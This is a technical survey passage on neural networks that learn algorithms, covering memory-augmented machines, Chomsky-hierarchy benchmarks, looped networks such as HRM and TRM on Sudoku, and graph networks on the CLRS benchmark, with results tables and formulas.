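The machine is hard to reproduce. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) notes that the original specification doesn't define the starting contents of the memory or the starting weightings. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, add that the fourth stage, computed as written, can round every weight to zero and then divide by zero. They compute that stage with logarithms instead and start every head at the first cell.

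Their simplified machine drops the search by content, and its head movements depend only on the current input symbol. This lets a computer work out many steps in parallel, making the machine up to ten times faster. Both the repaired original and the simplified version solved every task in their tests, including reversal, duplication and binary addition, with perfect accuracy at lengths not seen in training, so moving by position is enough for tasks like these.

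Two successors change how the controller finds its data. The Differentiable Neural Computer of 2016 adds what *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) calls "richer allocation and temporal-link mechanisms". Allocation tracks which cells are free, so that new data need not overwrite old data. Temporal links record the order in which the network wrote to cells, so that a head can follow that order even when the cells are not adjacent. In the Neural Random-Access Machine, which Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever published in the same year, a cell can hold the address of another cell, so the network can follow a chain of pointers. The network calculates with a fixed set of ready-made operations.

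### A benchmark from the theory of computation

Most of these designs were introduced with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. The Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956, offers a common scale. It sorts sets of strings by the simplest machine that can recognise them. Regular sets need only a fixed number of states. Context-free sets also need a stack, and context-sensitive sets need a tape whose length is limited by the input. The top level needs a full Turing machine.

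Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether this scale predicts which networks generalise to longer inputs. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. Four tasks are regular, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of b's. Four others, such as reversing a string or evaluating bracketed arithmetic modulo 5, are deterministic context-free, meaning that a machine with a stack can solve them without guessing. The other seven are context-sensitive and include duplicating a string, sorting, binary addition and binary multiplication.

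Delétang and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on random inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on inputs of 41 to 500. They ran every combination of design and task with ten seeds and three learning rates, and for some designs they also varied other settings. The score is the best run's digit accuracy, averaged over the test lengths, and 90% or more counts as success. Guessing gives 50% on most tasks and 20% on the rest.

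The tape network is similar to the Neural Turing Machine but simpler. It has a plain recurrent controller and a tape with soft moves. The table shows how many tasks each design passed.

| Design | Regular (4) | Deterministic context-free (4) | Context-sensitive (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stack network | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tape network | 4 | 3 | 4 |

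For the recurrent networks, the results largely match the theory. The only task above the regular level that the LSTM solved was sorting strings of five symbols, which needs only a few counters, and an LSTM can count. Every design failed one context-free task, solving an equation modulo 5, because the unknown can have five values and the machine has to track all five at once. The transformer's results don't fit the scale at all. It solved the sorting task and one regular task, but it failed the even-number-of-b's task with each of the five ways of marking positions that Delétang and colleagues tried.

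The threshold is lenient for tasks with long answers. The transformer passed sorting with a digit accuracy of 91.9%, at which it may get almost no string of several hundred symbols entirely right. Most other passing scores clear the threshold by a wider margin. The stack network's score for reversal and the tape network's score for addition both round to 100.0%.

Delétang and colleagues also looked at what the networks had learned. To reverse a string, the stack network pushed until the input ended and then popped. To evaluate bracketed arithmetic, it pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. To decide whether the number of b's was even, it left the stack unused. In sorting, it used mixtures of push and no change as counters, so the blur between the two actions was part of its method, although its best score was only 78.1%. The stack network failed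 to learn reversal when the training strings had fewer than ten symbols.

The best run shows whether training can find a procedure, but not how often it does. Averaged over seeds, the tape network's score drops from 100.0% to 74.3% on addition, 66.1% on finding a hidden symbol in a duplicated string, and 66.9% on carrying out a list of pushes and pops. The stack network was more consistent on the tasks it could learn, averaging 96.2% on reversal.

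The tape network also had help from its designers, who let its head jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, as well as write and move by one cell. Before duplicating a string, a head that moves only one cell at a time would have to find its way back to the start, which takes a number of steps proportional to the string's length. The tape network's head could get there in one jump. The designers supplied the distance, so the network had to learn only when to jump. They also gave it up to two extra steps per input symbol to work on the tape before answering. The network had this help in its four passes at the context-sensitive level, so those results don't show that training would find the same procedures if the head could move only one cell at a time.

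### Later designs on the same tasks

Several groups have since added stacks to transformers. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) reports that its network solves some deterministic context-free tasks that standard transformers can't, but that it can't handle the whole class, as a recurrent network with a stack can. In *StackTrans*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) put soft stacks between a transformer's layers. Their network scored 100% on three regular tasks and on reversal, 92% on carrying out pushes and pops, 60% on bracketed arithmetic and 48% on binary addition, no better than guessing.

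Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, explains why those scores are weak evidence for a growing memory. The stacks in StackTrans have a fixed size, and anything that overflows is lost. To speed up training, Zhang and colleagues also ran the stack moves across the layers for a single symbol instead of from one symbol to the next. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from using the stack as a stack. Training conditions also affect the scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the plain stack network scored 80% on reversal, compared with 100% in the best run by Delétang and colleagues.

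Designs without an external memory have made progress mainly on regular tasks. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports 100% on all four regular tasks for a recurrent unit that needs far fewer sequential steps than an ordinary one. Several transformers and linear recurrent networks failed in the same comparison. *xLSTM* (2024) trained about ten designs on strings of up to 40 symbols. On the hardest tasks, none generalized properly to longer strings, though the paper's own extended LSTM came closest. In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), a four-layer transformer could learn ten of the fifteen tasks. It stayed at chance on both kinds of modular arithmetic and on equations, and never gave a completely correct answer on multiplication or square roots.

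The clock-based memory in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* solved nine of the fifteen tasks, including duplication and addition, without an operation that jumps by the input length. Papazov and colleagues solved much longer arithmetic problems by training controllers on the steps of the calculation as well as the answers.

Multiplication is still difficult. The tape network had the best score in the original benchmark, 58.5%, and the clock-based memory reached 54%. Delétang and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of work multiplication takes, because the work their networks do grows only in proportion to the length of the input. A larger tape doesn't help with that, and a network with an external memory would have to take more steps per symbol as the input gets longer. Delétang and colleagues cite the Neural GPU among the designs that do this extra work, but did not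 test it.

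## Networks that repeat one block for as long as the problem needs

A looped network applies one block of weights to its state, feeds the result back into the same block, and repeats, so it can take more steps without more weights. The weights don't depend on the number of repeats, so a user can raise that number after training. Researchers usually train the block with few repeats on easy cases and then run it for longer on hard ones.

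A Neural GPU is also a looped network, but the length of the input fixes its number of steps. Length is often a poor guide to difficulty. One maze can have a longer solution than another of the same size, and every Sudoku has 81 cells, whether it is easy or hard. Most later looped networks don't fix the number of repeats this way, so the designer needs some other way to choose it.

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani, Kaiser and others introduced in 2018, uses the same weights at every depth, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer. It decides when to stop using adaptive computation time, a rule Alex Graves proposed in 2016. After each repeat, a small extra output estimates whether to continue, and the loss includes a penalty for long runs. Bansal, Emam and colleagues point out in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) that Dehghani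 and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of data it was trained on, so their results don't show whether extra repeats help with harder problems.

### Deep thinking networks

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, did test this. Their "deep thinking" network has the form

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

Here p is a convolutional layer that turns the input x into a state, r is a block of four convolutional layers, m is the number of repeats, and h is a group of three layers that produces the answer.

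One task was to compute prefix sums modulo 2. Output bit i is 1 if the first i input bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, so 100101 becomes 111001. Changing the first input bit flips every output bit, so information has to cross the whole string. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 32-bit strings. When they tested on 40-bit strings without extra repeats, networks with 9 to 11 repeats got 25% to 35% of answers entirely right. Feed-forward networks of the same depth, with separate weights for each layer, got 22% to 25%. With extra repeats, the looped networks got more than 90% right. In one run they plotted, the output bits settled in order from the start of the string.

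In the maze task, the network has to mark the shortest path between two points, and an answer counts only if every pixel is right. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 repeats solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes. When run for five more repeats, they solved over 70%.

These are small increases in size. When Bansal and colleagues ran such networks for much longer, accuracy often collapsed, which they call "overthinking". They made two changes. The first was to feed the input back in at every repeat, which they call recall:

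φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x])

Here φₖ is the state after k repeats, and the square brackets mean that the block receives the old state and the input x side by side. If the state has lost part of the problem, the block can recover that part from x.

The second change, the progressive loss, keeps the block from learning a routine that works only at a particular repeat, such as the fifth. For each batch of examples, with a training limit of m repeats, the procedure is:

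1. Draw a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n repeats without recording anything for the gradient.
3. Run k more repeats from the resulting state and compute the loss on the answer, L_prog.
4. Run m ordinary repeats from the input and compute their loss, L_max.
5. Adjust the weights to lower (1 − α)L_max + αL_prog.

The designer sets α. Bansal and colleagues used α = 0.01 for mazes and α = 1 for prefix sums, which removes the ordinary loss.

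After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 repeats, the networks with both re-feeding and progressive loss got over 97% of 512-bit prefix sums right, using about 200 repeats. Each repeat contains five convolutions, including the one that merges the input, so information moves about five places per repeat and needs about 100 repeats to cross 512 bits. Networks with re-feeding but no progressive loss reached the same accuracy in about twice as many repeats. Without re-feeding, networks solved almost no 512-bit strings.

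The progressive loss helped more on mazes. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes with re-feeding and the progressive loss, 83% with re-feeding alone, and essentially none without re-feeding. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 × 201. Another 20 answers had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and no answer had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues ran the block 2,000 times for a maze of that size and 20,000 times for an 801 × 801 maze.

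They also checked whether the networks settle on an answer. After 50 repeats, when a network had already solved a maze, they replaced its state with zeros, and it solved the maze again from the re-fed input. When they inserted the state from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. This is useful because the user can pick any large number of repeats without having to stop at exactly the right moment.

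### How often training succeeds

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained the re-feeding design 30 times on 32-bit prefix sums, with different random starting weights. Only 2 of the 30 networks got more than 90% of 512-bit strings right. All 30 networks held 32 numbers in each cell of the state, compared with 400 in Bansal and colleagues' networks, so this result doesn't give the original version's success rate. Wider networks were more likely to reach a low loss, but their loss had large spikes during training, and some runs ended in numerical overflow.

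Bear and colleagues traced the instability to growth in the state's values. They measured how much each convolution in the block can stretch its input, and the factor was usually above 1. Even a factor of 1.1 per repeat compounds to almost 14,000 after 100 repeats. A block can therefore stay stable for 30 repeats in training and overflow on a longer problem.

Their redesign scales the weights so that the block G always brings two states closer together:

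‖G(a, x) − G(b, x)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖, with K below 1

By a theorem of Stefan Banach, repeating such a block leads to a single final state for each input, whatever the starting state. With this constraint, 28 of 30 networks scored above 90% on 512-bit strings.

The constraint also weakens signals that have to travel far. With K = 0.9, at most 0.003% of a difference survives 100 repeats, but with K = 0.99, up to 37% can. Bear and colleagues therefore keep K just below 1. For any fixed K, a long enough string will still make the signal too faint for a real computer to read. When they trained the redesign on 9 × 9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that didn't work on larger ones, so they used 17 × 17 mazes for training and 33 × 33 for testing.

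### The window of useful repeats

Too many repeats can do harm even when the state stays at a reasonable size. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens in a simplified transformer that determines which nodes of a graph are connected. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and two nodes are connected if a path of edges joins them. Graph networks, which repeat a block that passes messages along the edges, also need to move information over a distance.

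The input is a table P with one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a random walker at node i will be at node j one step later. Raising P to the power m gives the probabilities after m steps. As m grows, the entry for two nodes approaches a fixed positive value if a path joins them and stays 0 otherwise, so a large enough m shows which nodes are connected. The simplified attention block multiplies three copies of its state together, so t loops correspond to 3ᵗ steps of the walk.

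Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, training the whole block comes down to setting a single number, γ. The state after t loops is

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where E is a table with the same value, 1/N, in all its cells, and N is the number of nodes. With γ = 1, the state is exactly the table for 3ᵗ steps. With γ below 1, the factor in front of the bracket shrinks with every loop and the state drifts towards E, in which every pair of nodes looks connected.

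Training settles on a value slightly below 1:

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1))

K is the number of loops in training, δ is the average error that remains after 3ᴷ steps, and κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph, minus one. The walk hasn't quite finished spreading after K loops, so the part of the state that depends on the graph has a small error, and shrinking that part a little lowers the loss. This shrinkage is harmless at K loops but compounds quickly when the network runs more.

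The table gives an example with γ = 0.999 and a graph of two separate 16-node paths. The network scores each pair of nodes by dividing the pair's entry by the geometric mean of the two nodes' diagonal entries, and labels the pair connected if the score is above 0.5.

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Factor | Score for the two ends of one path | Score for nodes on different paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
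| 4 | 81 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.498 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Four loops are too few for the walk to get from one end of a path to the other. Five, six or seven loops give the right answer for every pair. With eight loops, the network labels all 32 nodes as connected.

Yang and colleagues trained a block with 3 loops on graphs of 4-node paths and tested it on two 16-node paths. It was right about every pair with 6 loops, but failed with too few or too many. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.99998, and their cautious guarantee covers 6 to 10 loops. The lower end of the window depends on how hard the test graph is, and the upper end mostly on the training.

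Using more loops in training brings γ closer to 1 and widens the window, but it can also make training stall. In one experiment γ started near 0.96, which makes the factor at 6 loops less than one in a million, so the weights received almost no signal. Blocks trained with up to 4 loops converged, while those trained with 6 or 8 stayed close to their initial loss. Starting with γ closer to 1 avoided the stall, but a block initialized that way solved some harder graphs before any training.

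The proof covers a transformer without several standard parts, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether other tasks have a similar window. Their block also receives the graph only once, at the start, so it can't restore what the shrinking removes, as a network that receives the graph again at each repetition might.

### Looped and fixed-depth transformers compared

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares looped transformers with ordinary ones on a task that needs one operation after another. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to give each person's final colour. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps and supplied only the final answer. The small looped network has one transformer layer and receives the input again at every repeat. The small fixed-depth network has seven layers,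 so the two do about the same amount of computation on the training lengths. The table shows how often all five colours were right, averaged over three seeds.

| Network | 11 to 19 swaps | 20 to 40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Fixed depth, seven layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Fixed depth, twelve wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

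Looping clearly moved the point of failure but didn't remove it. On 40 to 80 swaps, no network got more than 0.2% of answers right, and the share of individual colours they got right was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The advantage also depended on the input format. In these runs each swap was a single symbol, and the network received no information about the swap's position. When Jung and colleagues added the usual position signals, the small looped network's score on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also spelled out each swap as a sentence of several symbols, the score fell to 0.3%.

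Jung and colleagues set the number of repeats equal to the number of swaps, in training and in the main tests, so the network didn't have to determine how long to run. In a separate test with one trained network, they multiplied the number of repeats by a constant. On 20 to 40 swaps, 25% more repeats raised accuracy from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the original number raised it only to 24.4%. Re-feeding the input therefore doesn't always prevent a decline.

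Other designers choose the number of repeats differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran extra repeats and used the most confident output. Bansal and colleagues trained their network to reach a stable final state, so that the exact number would not matter. Networks such as the Universal Transformer learn a stopping signal, so the user doesn't have to choose the number, but that signal can be wrong.

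### The Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive Models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines looping with a learned stopping signal. Its 27 million weights form two transformer modules, each with its own state. The low-level state z_L changes often and the high-level state z_H changes seldom. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give the updates as

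z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Several such cycles make up a segment. After each segment, the network produces an answer from z_H, and the stopping signal either ends the run or allows another segment, up to 16 segments in total.

Training applies the loss to the answer after every segment, which is called deep supervision. The gradient goes back only through the last update of each state, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of segments. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the state stops changing once the answer is right. At such a fixed point, one step gives roughly the same gradient as the whole chain of steps.

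The best-known test is Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. HRM trained on 1,000 of them, plus altered copies, and solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. This test differs from the larger mazes because every puzzle is the same size and the test puzzles are about as hard as the training ones.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced a few months later, replaces the two modules with one small two-layer network. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes the network as alternating between updates to a working state, z, and an answer state, y. In the Sudoku version, it updates z six times and then y once, and repeats this round three times per segment, for 21 calls. A full run of 16 segments takes 336 calls. Training backpropagates through only the last of the three rounds in each segment. With 5 million weights, TRM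 solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

### An easy puzzle and a false answer

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM Sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill. HRM sometimes got the puzzle with a single empty cell wrong throughout the run, and sometimes reached the right answer and then changed it. It remained stable on only about 75% of these puzzles, so the fixed-point assumption behind its training doesn't always hold. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles and had seen few nearly finished grids. Adding a partly filled copy of each puzzle to the training data removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

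Ren and Liu also tracked the loss on single puzzles from one segment to the next. It usually stayed flat for many segments and then dropped abruptly to zero. In some failures, the state settled at a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid. They conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, meaning that it stops at the first fixed point it reaches, right or wrong.

If so, more attempts should help, and Ren and Liu produced them in two ways. They ran nine versions of each Sudoku made by exchanging digits, for example turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3. These versions are equivalent, but HRM handles each as a new puzzle. They also ran ten copies of the network saved at different points late in training. The final answer was the majority vote among the runs that stopped by themselves.

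| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| With simplified training copies | 59.9% |
| With ten saved networks | 64.2% |
| With exchanged digits | 73.2% |
| With all three | 96.9% |

The improvement is large, but it needs many runs per puzzle, and exchanging digits relies on a symmetry the user has to know in advance. In later work, Glass and colleagues cite a probabilistic version of TRM that also uses many noisy runs, picks the best and solves 98.75% of the puzzles.

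### Later studies of the two models

The two-level structure seems to matter less than the looping. In Rodrigues and Kang's comparison, a transformer with a single looped state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM, while networks that didn't loop over the puzzle did much worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau, however, reported that TRM fell from 87.4% to 71.9% with a single state. Glass and colleagues argue that TRM's second state mainly helps to prevent overfitting, which would explain the drop, and their results support this. They built a single-state version in which some numbers change quickly and others are slow running averages, and the network produces its answer only from the slow ones. It reached 92.1% at its best, compared with 88.3% for their own TRM. Without the averaging, it solved 99% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles.

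TRM's results also depend on when training stops. In Glass and colleagues' two main runs, its score peaked at about 88% and then declined, ending at 70.0% with one seed and 84.6% with the other. Their one-state version ended within one percentage point of its peak.

Researchers disagree more about what the repeats do. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM's behaviour as gradual refinement, because the number of wrong cells, averaged over many puzzles, falls steadily over the 16 segments. Ren and Liu found the same smooth average. It is consistent with their account of sudden jumps, since jumps at different times in different puzzles would also produce a steady average.

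*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) casts more doubt on the idea that these networks get stuck on wrong answers. Krishna, Singh and colleagues ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 segments instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version with a feed-forward layer instead. In both versions, more than two thirds of the puzzles unsolved at the usual limit only needed more time. With attention, these late solutions took a median of 62 segments. On the puzzles still unsolved after 512 segments, the network's state kept changing, which doesn't fit the idea that it gets stuck at a false fixed point.

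They did confirm the sudden jump. In 99.3% of the late solutions, the high-level state changed more at the segment that solved the puzzle than at any earlier segment. The attention version solved 875 puzzles. In 859 of them it kept the correct answer once it had found it, and in the other 16 it lost the answer but recovered it by the end.

The difference may come partly from the models, since Ren and Liu studied HRM and Krishna and colleagues studied TRM. For these TRMs, at least, the 16-segment limit was the main reason for failure, and no window closed within 512 segments. Running that long takes up to 32 times as much computation. Long runs are easier to use on Sudoku than on most tasks, because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules and stop the loop as soon as it passes.

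## Graph networks trained to carry out textbook algorithms

A graph network also applies the same block repeatedly, but it stores its state on the nodes of a graph, and the edges of each input determine which nodes exchange information. This suits problems such as finding the shortest route through a road network, where the connections differ between inputs. Petar Veličković and Charles Blundell gave the field its usual name, neural algorithmic reasoning, in 2021.

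### Message passing and shortest paths

In one round of message passing, each node collects a message from every neighbour, combines the messages and updates its own state. Leaving out the original input, which the network reads again in every round, the form that Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) give in *Tackling GNARLy Problems* is

m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_u, e_uv), summed over the neighbours u of v

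h_v ← U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the state of node v, e_uv holds the numbers attached to the edge between u and v, and M and U are small learned networks. Every node uses the same M and U, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size. Many designs take the average or the maximum of the messages instead of the sum.

Bellman–Ford, a textbook algorithm that finds the shortest path from a start node to every other node, has almost the same form. Each node keeps the shortest distance found so far, d_v, and in every round it computes

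d_v ← min(d_v, min over u of (d_u + w_uv))

where w_uv is the length of the edge. The message is d_u + w_uv, the combining step is a minimum, and the update keeps the old distance if it is shorter.

An example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, and five edges, S–A (length 4), S–B (1), A–B (2), A–C (1) and B–C (5). The table shows the distances from S.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
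| 0 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A computes that the route through B is shorter than its direct edge. This result reaches C only in round 3, because information moves one edge per round. A graph of n nodes needs at most n − 1 rounds.

### Why a minimum extends better than a sum

A node that takes the minimum of its incoming messages keeps only the shortest distance, so adding ten neighbours with longer routes doesn't change the result. A node can't recover the minimum from a plain sum. Distances of 5 and 6 have the same sum as 4 and 7, but the minimum is 5 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

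A network can imitate a minimum with a sum if it transforms the messages first. It can sum exp(−5x) over all the distances x it receives, take the logarithm and divide by −5. If five neighbours all send a distance of 3, this gives 2.68, and the network can learn to add the missing 0.32. If 60 neighbours all send 3, the same network returns 2.50, because the correction was right only for the number of neighbours in the training graphs. With a built-in minimum, the network only has to learn the addition d_u + w_uv.

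Experiments on breadth-first search, which spreads out from a start node one edge at a time and marks the nodes it reaches, suggest the same. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained one design with 23 seeds on graphs of at most 16 nodes. All 23 networks were right on much larger, dense graphs when nodes averaged their neighbours' states, but 15 of the 23 failed when nodes summed them. The nodes in those graphs had 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 in training.

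The best way to combine messages depends on the task. A maximum or minimum doesn't reflect how many messages arrive, since three identical messages give the same result as thirty. Schutz and colleagues tried both the maximum and the sum on each of their problems. The maximum did better on all four textbook algorithms they tested, while the sum did better on minimum vertex cover, which asks for the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge.

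### The CLRS benchmark

Most work in the field uses the CLRS benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues published in 2022. It covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and is named after the initials of its authors, Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. The algorithms include sorting, searching, graph algorithms, string matching and geometry. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the benchmark is designed to test networks on much larger inputs than they trained on. Networks train on inputs of up to 16 items, and the standard test uses 64.

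The network receives every problem as a graph. A list to be sorted, for example, becomes a graph with one node per element and edges between all pairs. The answer is often a pointer from each node to another, such as the previous node on the shortest path or the previous element in sorted order.

The benchmark also supplies hints, which are the intermediate states of the reference algorithm. For Bellman–Ford they include the distances after each round. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into lists of numbers, the graph network (called the processor) runs one round, and decoders read off the next hints. The loss adds the error on every hint to the error on the final answer:

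L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

This is step supervision, which researchers also use for arithmetic. The network may receive the true hints at each step in training, but in testing it has to continue from its own predictions, although it usually runs for the same number of steps as the reference algorithm.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The usual score is node accuracy, the share of individual output entries that are correct, averaged over the 30 tasks. Even the first baselines did well on small inputs. A plain message-passing network averaged 96.6% on the benchmark's validation set, whose inputs are no larger than those in training.

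Bellman–Ford keeps one number per node, but other algorithms need one per pair of nodes. Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest path between every pair, repeatedly checks whether a route through a third node k is shorter:

D_ij ← min(D_ij, D_ik + D_kj)

In 2022 Ibarz and colleagues introduced a triplet processor, which computes a message for every group of three nodes, so its computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes. For each pair of nodes, it keeps the maximum over the third node. It averaged 80.0% at size 64, but only 48.5% on Floyd–Warshall itself.

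G-ForgetNet (2024) discards most of the state carried between rounds, because each step of these algorithms depends only on the current hints and the input. RANR (2024) replaces the maximum with a recurrent network that processes the messages one at a time. It scored 87.1% on quickselect, which finds an item of a given rank in an unsorted list, compared with 0.5% for the triplet processor. But it scored 26.3% on finding the nodes whose removal would split a graph, where the triplet processor scored 91.0%.

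FloydNet, by Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), keeps a state for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the pair (i, k), it builds a candidate from the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for each middle node j, then combines the candidates by attention. It learns how to combine the states, whereas Floyd–Warshall uses a fixed minimum and addition. The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) also updates pairs through a middle node. Half of its channels count the middle nodes that pass two learned tests and output only comparisons between these counts.

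| Network | Average at size 64 | Weakest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet processor, 2022 | 80.0% | Quickselect 0.5%, string matching 19.5% |
| G-ForgetNet, 2024 | 82.9% | Quickselect 6.3%, string matching 12.5% |
| RANR, 2024 | 75.8% | String matching 4.5%, matrix-chain order 25.1% |
| FloydNet, 2026 | 96.6% | Quickselect 80.3%, optimal search tree 82.9% |
| Mohsenvand's network, 2026 | 97.0% | Depth-first search 73.0% |

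String matching here means the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a pattern in a text. The algorithms for matrix-chain order and the optimal search tree each fill in a table of partial solutions.

FloydNet averages 96.6% when trained on an unlimited supply of freshly drawn examples, but 90.1% with the benchmark's fixed training set. On string matching, the version trained on the fixed set scored 100% on the small validation inputs but 27.4% at size 64, where the version trained on fresh examples scored 99.4%.

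Hints helped FloydNet on only a few tasks. They raised its score on depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before turning back, from 75.1% to 100%, but lowered its score on binary search from 94.5% to 24.7%. These changes can't be attributed to hints alone, because predicting hints takes so much memory that Yu and colleagues used 8 layers with them and 32 to 80 without. The version with hints ran out of memory on nine tasks. Mohsenvand points out that 10 of FloydNet's 30 published scores come from runs with hints, and that its runs without hints average 94.8%.

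Mohsenvand's network trains only on answers. One network per task averaged 97.0%, and a single network trained on all 30 tasks averaged 97.2%. Choosing a version of the design for each task gave 98.0%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results, and the choices fixed beforehand gave 94.8%.

These networks also differ in whether they can run for more steps without adding weights. FloydNet's number of weights grows in proportion to its depth, reaching 144 million at 64 layers, so its layers don't share weights and a user can't simply run it for longer. Mohsenvand's looped block has 146,552 weights and can repeat any number of times.

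A graph with 64 nodes may need only a few steps. In the benchmark's Bellman–Ford test, the longest of the shortest paths in each graph has only 4 to 7 edges. Mohsenvand therefore tested saved networks on a road map of 250 towns, the farthest of them 63 roads from the start. Three runs of the standard version found the right previous town on the route for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. Another version, which keeps only yes-or-no bits and route lengths after each loop and discards its continuous state, got all 250 right in all three runs. However, a hand-written rule computes those route lengths with exact addition and minimum, so the network had much less to learn.

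### Node accuracy and whole graphs

One wrong pointer can make the whole answer wrong, because every path through that node may then be wrong. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) therefore uses graph accuracy, the share of graphs whose whole answer is correct, and notes that the gap between graph accuracy and node accuracy grows with the size of the graph.

Schutz and colleagues tested how well pⁿ, the formula for independent errors, predicts the triplet processor's graph accuracy. They raised its node accuracy to the power of 64 and compared the result with the share of graphs on which every pointer matched the reference answer. They also counted correct answers that differ from the reference, since many graphs have several valid search trees. They averaged the figures over five seeds.

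| Task | Node accuracy to the power of 64 | Every pointer matches | Any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 85.0% | 87.4% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first search | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Bellman–Ford | 14.2% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Prim's algorithm | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Prim's algorithm finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes. FloydNet reports a node accuracy on this task of 87.6% for the triplet processor and 99.7% for its own model. If that model's errors are independent, it would get about 81% of graphs entirely right.

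Schutz and colleagues take a different approach, based on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Their network picks one node at a time, and ordinary code performs the update, such as comparing two distances. After training to imitate the algorithm, it solved all graphs in both search tasks, 93.6% with Bellman–Ford and 59.0% with Prim's algorithm. The last two figures are generous because a run counts as a success if it reaches a correct answer at any point before the step limit. Training on rewards alone worked less well, and no Bellman–Ford run got above 40% on validation graphs.

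### Premature floods

A network can fit every hint in training and still fail on larger graphs. In breadth-first search, the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a recurrent processor of about 200,000 weights on 6,000 small graphs, 99% of which had no node more than five edges from the start. They then tested it on chains of 64 groups of 16 nodes, with every node joined to all the others in its group. The search takes 77 steps on average on these chains.

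Seventeen of 23 networks got every pointer right. The other six did not, although they had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On the chains, they followed the search correctly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search got there. One network began doing so at step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

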